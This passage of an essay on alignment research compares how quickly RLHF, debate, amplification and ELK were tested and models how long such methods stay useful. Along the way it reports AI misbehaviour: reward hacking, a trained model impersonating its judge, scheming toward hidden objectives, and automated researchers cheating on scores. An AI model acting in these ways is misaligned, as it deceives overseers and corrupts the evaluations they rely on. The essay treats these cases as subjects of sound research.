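Debate also requires training two players against each other. Irving and colleagues considered this an advantage in 2018, although it sounds expensive. As each player improves, the other faces a stronger opponent, so nobody has to design a sequence of harder tasks. Researchers had already used such self-play successfully in Go, chess and the video game Dota 2.

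The larger expense was probably finding rules that worked. Bowman and colleagues noted that prompting a model to argue can approximate debate, but that the full method requires training the two sides with opposing incentives. Most of the studies before 2026 stopped at the approximation. Testing prompted debaters takes only a few hundred debates and some judges, while training debaters requires a verdict on each of thousands of debates. If the rules are bad, the whole training run may fail, as Kenton and colleagues found when they let the critic write as much as it liked. Model judges made that many verdicts affordable, so some of the cost fell because models improved. By comparison, the human labels and computing for a 2017 experiment on RLHF cost about as much as a restaurant meal.

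Commercial demand explains what happened after the first tests better than it explains the tests themselves. In 2021, Cotra didn't think human feedback seemed very profitable yet. She pointed out that Christiano had led the 2020 work on summaries because he was concerned about long-term risks, and guessed that without him, comparable work would have been published about a year later. Demand came later, when customers preferred the models trained this way, and it then funded repeated tests on ordinary tasks.

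Cotra also expected companies to be less interested in the next step, going beyond what human raters can recognise, and the record fits this fairly well. Customers can tell when an answer is more helpful, but not when it contains a subtle error that a judge would have missed. Kenton and colleagues presented debate as a remedy for reward hacking, a problem that lowers the quality of models companies are training now. If more developers see debate this way, the next tests may come sooner.

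### Do researchers choose the easier problems?

John Wentworth gives a less flattering explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers. One spends several months on ELK, learns why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. The other spends the time on debate, produces some toy results and gets more funding. As this repeats across the field, most people end up working on whatever yields results. Neither newcomer has to be dishonest, and Wentworth grants that the easy problems could be the right ones.

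ELK was tested sooner than debate, the opposite of what we would expect if this determined the timing. But Wentworth also describes a third newcomer, who sees that tampering with sensors could make some failures undetectable, can't think of anywhere to begin, and turns to an easier version of the problem. Much of the experimental work on ELK does study an easier version, using facts the researchers can look up. His account therefore helps explain which version of a problem people test, but not how long they take to start. He admits that he is speculating about what other people are thinking, and he assumes that most of the field is avoiding the hard problems.

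Cotra had also written that conceptual research is foggy and needs a taste that is hard to define, whereas a good software engineer might learn to run experiments on existing models in 6 to 12 months. She welcomed this as a way for the field to grow. Wentworth thinks the field has grown by recruiting people who can't make progress on its central problems, which he thinks require roughly the skills of a physicist with a doctorate. Both expect experiments to attract more people than theory does, so a method that needs another theoretical idea before anyone can test it will probably wait longer than one that needs only engineering.

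### The same authors, different waits

Christiano and Amodei both co-wrote the main papers on RLHF, debate and amplification, which appeared within 16 months of one another while both men worked at OpenAI. These papers offer an unusually direct way to check whether theory-first methods wait because their inventors enjoy theory and leave the testing to others. If the two men's tastes decided how soon a method was tested, all three methods should have had similar lags.

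All three papers include experiments, so the researchers' interest in theory can't explain the whole difference in timing. The methods also required different abilities from the models. RLHF needed only an agent that could learn to play a game, while debate and amplification needed models that could use ordinary language. Without such models, the researchers tested those two methods on pixels and puzzles instead.

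It may still explain some of the later delay. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues could build on a long line of earlier work on human feedback, and the three papers had different co-authors. Christiano also found an objection to amplification and returned to theory, so the method lost the person most likely to organise a full test. Models could probably fill every role now, so their weakness is no longer a convincing reason for the missing test, and priorities seem to matter more.

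### What four famous cases leave out

Four methods are too few to separate this many explanations, especially since Christiano co-wrote all four main papers. The methods are also well known for different reasons, RLHF because it worked. If someone had tested another method immediately in 2017 and it had failed, few people would remember it, so prompt testing may look more closely tied to success than it is. Theoretical proposals that nobody ever tested are also easy to forget, and leaving them out makes the typical wait for theory-first work look shorter than it is.

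A simpler procedure and a later start didn't guarantee that a proposal would be tested quickly. In 2020, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed market making, a less famous variant of debate in which a single debater tries to change a prediction of what the judge will conclude. Language models were better by then than when debate was proposed two years earlier, but in November 2022 Bowman and colleagues still listed market making among the techniques that nobody had shown to work.

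Weak-to-strong generalisation is an exception because it was tested without a long wait. Recchia and colleagues describe it as training a strong model on labels from a weaker one to see whether it can outperform its teacher. The method addresses the same worry as debate, but Collin Burns and his co-authors went straight to training models because they started from an experiment that was already possible. They had no general argument that the strong model would keep outperforming its teacher at every level of capability, so they could test the method sooner but with less promise of durability.

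### Medicine's seventeen years

Medical researchers have studied delays of this kind for longer, and often say that research takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found three sources for the number, each measuring something different. One measured the time from original research to use in practice. Another traced research on newborn babies back through four generations of papers. The third gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market.

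The first of these estimates, 17 years, is the sum of averages from studies of separate stages. One of those studies reported a range of 6 to 13 years, and including that range makes the total 17 to 23 years. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on medical delays but could compare few of them. Only one measured the time until doctors used the treatment.

Their review also shows that medical practice doesn't always follow the evidence. Drugs that dissolve blood clots in heart attack patients became a standard recommendation six years after trials supported them. Doctors also widely gave patients lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years without evidence that it worked. RLHF is a milder case, since only its hard claim went untested while developers were using it.

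Publication delays can also make a method seem to have waited longer for a test than it did. Morris and colleagues cite research in which trials with negative or inconclusive results took six to eight years to reach publication, compared with four to five for positive ones. If alignment researchers are similarly slow to publish failures, some of the gaps in the table may include tests that people ran but never reported.

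Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to make estimates of research time comparable. They chose 11 events that usually have a clear date, such as the first patient joining a study or a regulator approving a treatment, and arranged them along overlapping tracks instead of a single line. Theory and testing overlap in alignment too. Theorists were still fixing problems with debate as an alignment method in 2025, two years after others had begun training models to debate, so no single date separates theory from testing.

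Delay lowers the return on medical research even when the treatment eventually works. Morris and colleagues describe an estimate that health gains from British research on heart disease returned 9% a year on the money spent, assuming a 17-year lag. The estimate rose to 13% with a 10-year lag and fell to 6% with a 25-year lag. They add that some delay is worthwhile because it takes time to find out whether a treatment is safe.

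In June 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* considered how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. People were receiving the first vaccines that December, so at least some of the usual wait depends on how badly people want the result. No amount of urgency in 2018 would have led within a few months to a model that could debate in ordinary language. But more urgency might well have shortened the nearly three years between the first attempts to train debaters and the August 2026 experiment.

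## Whether late validation cancels the advantage of lasting longer

A treatment that reaches patients late still does some good, so the estimated return on British heart research stayed positive even with a 25-year lag. But an alignment method can be useless if it arrives after developers have built the systems they needed it for. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how long each method takes to test, how likely it is to pass, how long it then works and how far ahead developers are planning.

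### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a tuned method takes six months to test, has a 70% chance of passing and then works for three years. Suppose also that a theory-first method takes six years to test, has a 30% chance of passing and then works for fifteen years. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured these things for a real method.

Count a year as covered if developers have a method that has passed its tests and still works. Over a planning period of T years, a method that takes t years to test, passes with probability p and lasts L years gives

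expected years of cover = p × min(L, T − t)

where min picks the smaller number. The answer is zero if the period ends before the test does.

| Planning period | Tuned method | Theory-first method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1 | 0 |
| 10 years | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 years | 2.1 | 4.2 |

The theory-first method waits six years for its test. Over twenty years, that leaves fourteen years after the test, for a total of 0.3 × 14 = 4.2. The two methods break even at thirteen years, when the theory-first method has had seven years after its test and each method's total is 2.1 (0.3 × 7 for the theory-first method).

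Over ten years, extra durability adds no cover for the theory-first method, because only four years remain after the test. Even if the method lasted a century, it would provide only 1.2 years of cover (0.3 × 4). Cutting the wait from six years to three would bring it level with the tuned method. Over five years, even an instant test wouldn't bring it level, because it would provide only 1.5 years of cover (0.3 × 5).

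Developers can also use both methods. The tuned method stops working after three and a half years, before the theory-first method is ready, so over twenty years the pair provides 6.3 years of cover. Developers then have to decide whether the 4.2 extra years are worth the cost of the research.

### Two changes to the assumptions

In the example, the theory-first method's fifteen years begin when it passes its test. But a method may become obsolete fifteen years after someone proposes it, whether or not it has been tested. If so, the theory-first method provides cover only from year six to year fifteen, and its twenty-year figure falls from 4.2 to 2.7. The tuned method loses very little from the same change because it spends only six months in testing.

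The example also assumes that developers give up on the tuned method once it stops working. If they instead adjust it and test it again, the tuned method comes out well ahead. Each cycle takes three and a half years and provides 2.1 years of cover on average, so twenty years provide about 12 years of cover. This assumes that a version which fails its test provides no cover for the whole cycle. If developers could try another version immediately, the total would be about 16 years.

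However, developers can repair a method only if they notice that it has stopped working. Suppose they miss 70% of these failures and go on trusting the failed method for the rest of the period. The tuned method's 12 years of coverage then fall to about 4.2, the same as the theory-first method's. Its uncovered years are also more dangerous because developers still trust the method, whereas developers who know they have no working method can hold back a system.

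Some methods may also stop working in ways that nobody can fix. If a method depends on judges recognising good answers and they no longer can, adjusting the training settings won't help. Durability is therefore useful mainly where a failure would go unnoticed or couldn't be fixed.

### Would anyone notice?

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), including Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate, give reasons to expect unnoticed failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. At every step, someone has to estimate the chance that the new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

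In most sciences, later work corrects mistaken estimates. Physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to drop the idea. Being wrong about the aether did little harm, but an estimate that is too optimistic about a powerful AI could lead a company to deploy the AI before anyone finds the error.

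Such estimates combine many pieces of evidence, which may share a flaw. The conclusion could then be badly wrong even if each paper was sound on its own terms. Suppose the odds that a model is scheming start out even and each of ten papers halves them. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and provide only as much evidence as one, the chance is still one in three.

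This supports the case for durable methods, with two qualifications. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They also doubt that debate in its current form can handle this kind of estimate, because it has no good way of combining uncertain, overlapping evidence. So debate is still incomplete for one of the tasks where a durable method would be most valuable.

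### What has lasted of RLHF

A tuned method may last much longer than three years. Developers still use parts of RLHF more than nine years after the 2017 paper, although they have found replacements for each of its main components.

RLAIF replaces the human raters in RLHF with an AI model. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites results in which RLAIF matched RLHF on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost, but notes that RLAIF inherits many of RLHF's problems.

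Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Its inventors wanted something simpler because, as *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) explains, RLHF was complicated, expensive to run and often unstable. DPO starts from the same reward with the same penalty for moving away from the original model. If a policy maximises that reward perfectly, the score of each output must be

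r = β log(π ÷ ρ) + a constant

where π is again the policy's probability of giving the output, ρ is the original model's and β is the strength of the penalty. The policy's own probabilities therefore imply a score for every output. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, so the constant disappears. Suppose training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. With β = 0.1, A's implied score is about 0.14 higher, which predicts that people will choose A about 53% of the time. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions fit people's actual choices.

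DPO hasn't made the older method, RLHF, obsolete. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), carefully tuned RLHF can still outperform DPO when preferences are harder to learn, especially if the model benefits from exploring new outputs during training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) goes further by removing the preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps RLHF's objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The program gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. This method suits mathematics and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

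The Chinese company DeepSeek used both kinds of reward to train its reasoning model R1. Its researchers used only fixed rules in the reasoning stage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that they avoided learned reward models when training R1's predecessor on reasoning because they feared reward hacking. They added preferences in a later stage to make R1 more helpful and safer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that they obtained the pairs of answers for the helpfulness reward by prompting another DeepSeek model.

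In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026), Lambert calls RLHF "now just one piece of post-training". Post-training is the work developers do on a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. He thinks RLHF mainly contributes style and other preferences that are hard to specify. After ChatGPT came out, many papers offered cheaper approximations, but he says later work repeatedly found that developers can't easily do without RLHF and related methods.

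The idea of learning from comparisons survived the move from Atari games to language models, although its inventors had no general argument that it would. This is evidence against the view that only theory-first methods last. Several groups also found replacements for the method's weak parts while products were already using it, which fits the version of the example in which developers keep repairing a tuned method.

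The easy claim, that people can train a model to do things they recognise as good, survived. None of the three replacements extends this to answers that the judges can't recognise as good. RLAIF still relies on a judge's opinion, DPO relies on a set of preferences, and RLVR works only where a program can check the result. When DeepSeek's researchers wanted to optimise heavily for correct reasoning, they chose tasks that didn't need a judge. This sensibly avoids the hard claim, but it leaves out the open-ended questions for which researchers proposed debate and amplification.

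### Debate's argument and its settings

The argument for debate came before the experiments. It says that an opponent who gains by exposing errors should show the judge things the judge would have missed. It hardly had to change between the image classifier of 2018 and the reasoning models of August 2026, because it doesn't depend on what kind of network the opponent is.

The 2026 game is evidence that debate can survive a change of architecture, but debate had faced few tests before then. Nobody trained language models to debate until 2023, so the idea lasted its first five years partly because nobody had tried it. Theorists also had to revise it to deal with obfuscated arguments, and the 2026 game used a critic instead of two debaters with their own answers.

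Many parts of the implementation also did not come from any theorem. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques and cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, because training two players at once was less stable. They also trained the model on one randomly chosen turn at a time while keeping the earlier turns fixed. The 2018 proposal had already specified short statements, but only experiments could show that 150 words was short enough. Kenton and colleagues say that balancing the game takes care and repeated attempts.

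Such settings may need changing for every new generation of models. Suppose that each set lasts three years and takes six months to replace, while the idea lasts fifteen years. After passing its first test, the theory-first method in the example provides cover for twelve of the remaining fourteen years. Its average cover over the twenty years falls only from 4.2 years to 3.6, provided that every replacement works.

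That proviso weakens the main argument for durability, because even if the idea lasts, someone still has to notice when the settings fail. Kenton and colleagues could tell that long critiques were leading the judge to wrong verdicts because they knew the correct answers. On a question without a known answer, a word limit that had stopped working might be as hard to notice as a failure of RLHF.

Kenton and colleagues give a reason to expect debate to need less repair than other remedies for reward hacking. The model being trained also supplies the critic, so the help the judge receives should improve as the model does. This is plausible, but recognising an error and persuading a weak judge of it are different skills. So far the evidence comes from one trained model and two versions of the same judge.

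### Did theorists foresee the right failures?

A method designed to withstand imagined failures will last only if the real failures are similar. In Christiano's 2021 story about human feedback, from *My research methodology*, a system wins approval with a faked video. Five years later, the RLAIF baseline in the debate experiment failed in a similar way, by impersonating the judge and so looking successful without being correct.

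The details were very different. The system Christiano described deceived people covertly, while the 2026 model wrote text that anyone reading its solution could see, and it began doing so early in a single training run. He foresaw the kind of failure, but learning its form and timing required experiments. It is still unknown whether the more ambitious version he described will follow.

Theorists also missed important problems. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and others found that a model that learns reward hacking can become misaligned more generally. Christiano's story doesn't include this step, because the system in it deceives people only to get a better rating. Irving and colleagues, on the other hand, feared cycles between honesty and lying that have not clearly appeared.

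This record supports using theory to decide what to look for. It is weaker evidence that researchers must design the remedy long in advance, because a fairly small version of the predicted failure appeared while people could still study it. If similar warnings precede the dangerous version, developers can repair tuned methods as they go. Otherwise, they will need a method that already works.

### Six years in doublings

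Calendar years may be the wrong unit for measuring how long a method lasts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses METR's results to estimate that this length, at an 80% success rate, has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if the newest model is included. On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months in February 2026, down from eight months in November 2025.

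Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven in an earlier period. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks two years later.

At this pace, the length of the tasks models can complete doubles three times in a year, an eightfold increase. It would double one and a half times during a six-month test and eighteen times during a six-year test, the latter an increase by a factor of about 260,000. The last figure is an extrapolation, not a forecast. AISI warns that the trend is not a law, and its set of cybersecurity tasks includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more. But even if the pace soon slows greatly, by the end of a six-year test a method could face very different systems from those its inventors had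 in mind.

Faster progress also shortens how long methods last. A tuned method that stops working after nine doublings lasts five and a quarter years if each doubling takes seven months, and three years if each takes four months. If a theory-first method can also withstand only a fixed amount of progress, its useful life would shorten by the same proportion.

How faster AI progress affects the wait depends on what researchers are waiting for. Researchers working on debate spent the first years waiting for models that could argue, and faster progress would have brought those models sooner. Nearly three years passed between the first training attempts and the August 2026 experiment, which is about eight doublings at the recent pace. Better models helped during that period too, but researchers also had to design the game and find rules that worked. Acceleration is worst for methods that still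 need a lot of slow human thinking, and ELK seems to be the clearest case.

Task length is only a rough guide here, because a model can complete longer tasks without its results becoming harder to check. Kenton and colleagues also expect each generation of models to judge the next, so the judge would improve as well. If the gap between the judge and the model it judges stayed about the same, task length might double many times without endangering debate.

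### Can AI systems do the testing?

Shortening the six-year wait would help the theory-first method, and AI systems already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy and deception, in smaller models. Five copies worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results.

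The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test that the automated researchers had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The automated researchers overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150.

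Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. Chen's team also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an automated researcher resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from confirmed cheating.

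In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The audit covered only the ten failures that Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally well aligned overall.

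These results mostly help tuned methods. If a six-month test shrinks to a few days, developers can replace a failed method almost at once, and in the example the tuned method would cover nearly all of the twenty years as long as someone noticed each failure. The experiments provide less evidence about durability, because Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is the kind of change a durable method has to withstand.

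They also single out scalable oversight and ELK as hard to supervise. Their automated researchers needed a benchmark, and nobody has one for whether a judge can recognise answers beyond human knowledge. Researchers can partly test this with questions whose answers they know. Anthropic reports a project of this kind on weak-to-strong generalisation. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and Anthropic's researchers had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

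The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) why automation may help some research much more than the rest. He distinguishes work that aims to raise a number, ordinary science and conceptual research. Ordinary scientists can test a hypothesis against new data or check the mathematics. Conceptual researchers, like philosophers, mostly have to think about an argument and discuss it, and they often keep disagreeing. His examples of conceptual alignment research include the original work on amplification, debate and ELK.

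Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can evaluate it when they need to. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual in his sense because others could test its predictions. Debate has partly become ordinary science for the same reason, now that researchers can train models to do it. Automated researchers could probably speed up the next experiments on debate a good deal. They would help less where ELK still needs a new idea, because people can't easily tell a good idea from one that merely sounds good.

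Bowkis and colleagues think such mistakes will be harder to find in AI-generated research than in human research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Carlsmith notes that if a flawed idea in capabilities research ruins a training run, the company can try again, but it may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

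Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful, because automated experiments could improve the tools for checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether debate helps people find them. Such experiments would speed up tests of theory-first methods. Halving the six-year wait in the earlier example would let the theory-first method match an unrepaired tuned method over ten years, but not one that automated researchers kept repairing.

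### What a late test is worth

Defenders of theory-first work can reply that a late test at least uses relevant models. RLHF's first test, on games and simulated robots, gave very little evidence about whether people could judge a chatbot's answers, so researchers had to test it again on language. The August 2026 test of debate used models that could reason at length and a judge that fell behind during training, as developers expect in practice. A success under those conditions is stronger evidence than an early success on a game.

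But researchers can test a tuned method on the same models in the same year, and by then they will know much more about how it fails. Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari experiments in 2018 that freezing the reward model can lead to reward hacking, and this was also true of language models. Even a late test would not cover every model that matters. Bowkis and colleagues say that researchers can still reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people, so both debate and RLHF would have to be used on stronger models without a reliable test.

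The strongest argument against valuing durability is that no method has to last very long. Carlsmith suggests aiming first for an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and that such systems could then help with the rest of the alignment problem. If he is right, today's methods need to work only until that point, and a method that would last fifteen years gains no value from the years after it.

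That first system would still have to be safe, and people would have to judge research that they could not fully check. Carlsmith includes debate and decomposition among the techniques they might use. This gives theory-first methods a reason to exist even on a short timetable, though not the usual one of durability. Debate would have to be ready in time and work on models at about the level of human experts, but it could be worth the wait even if it stopped working a year later.
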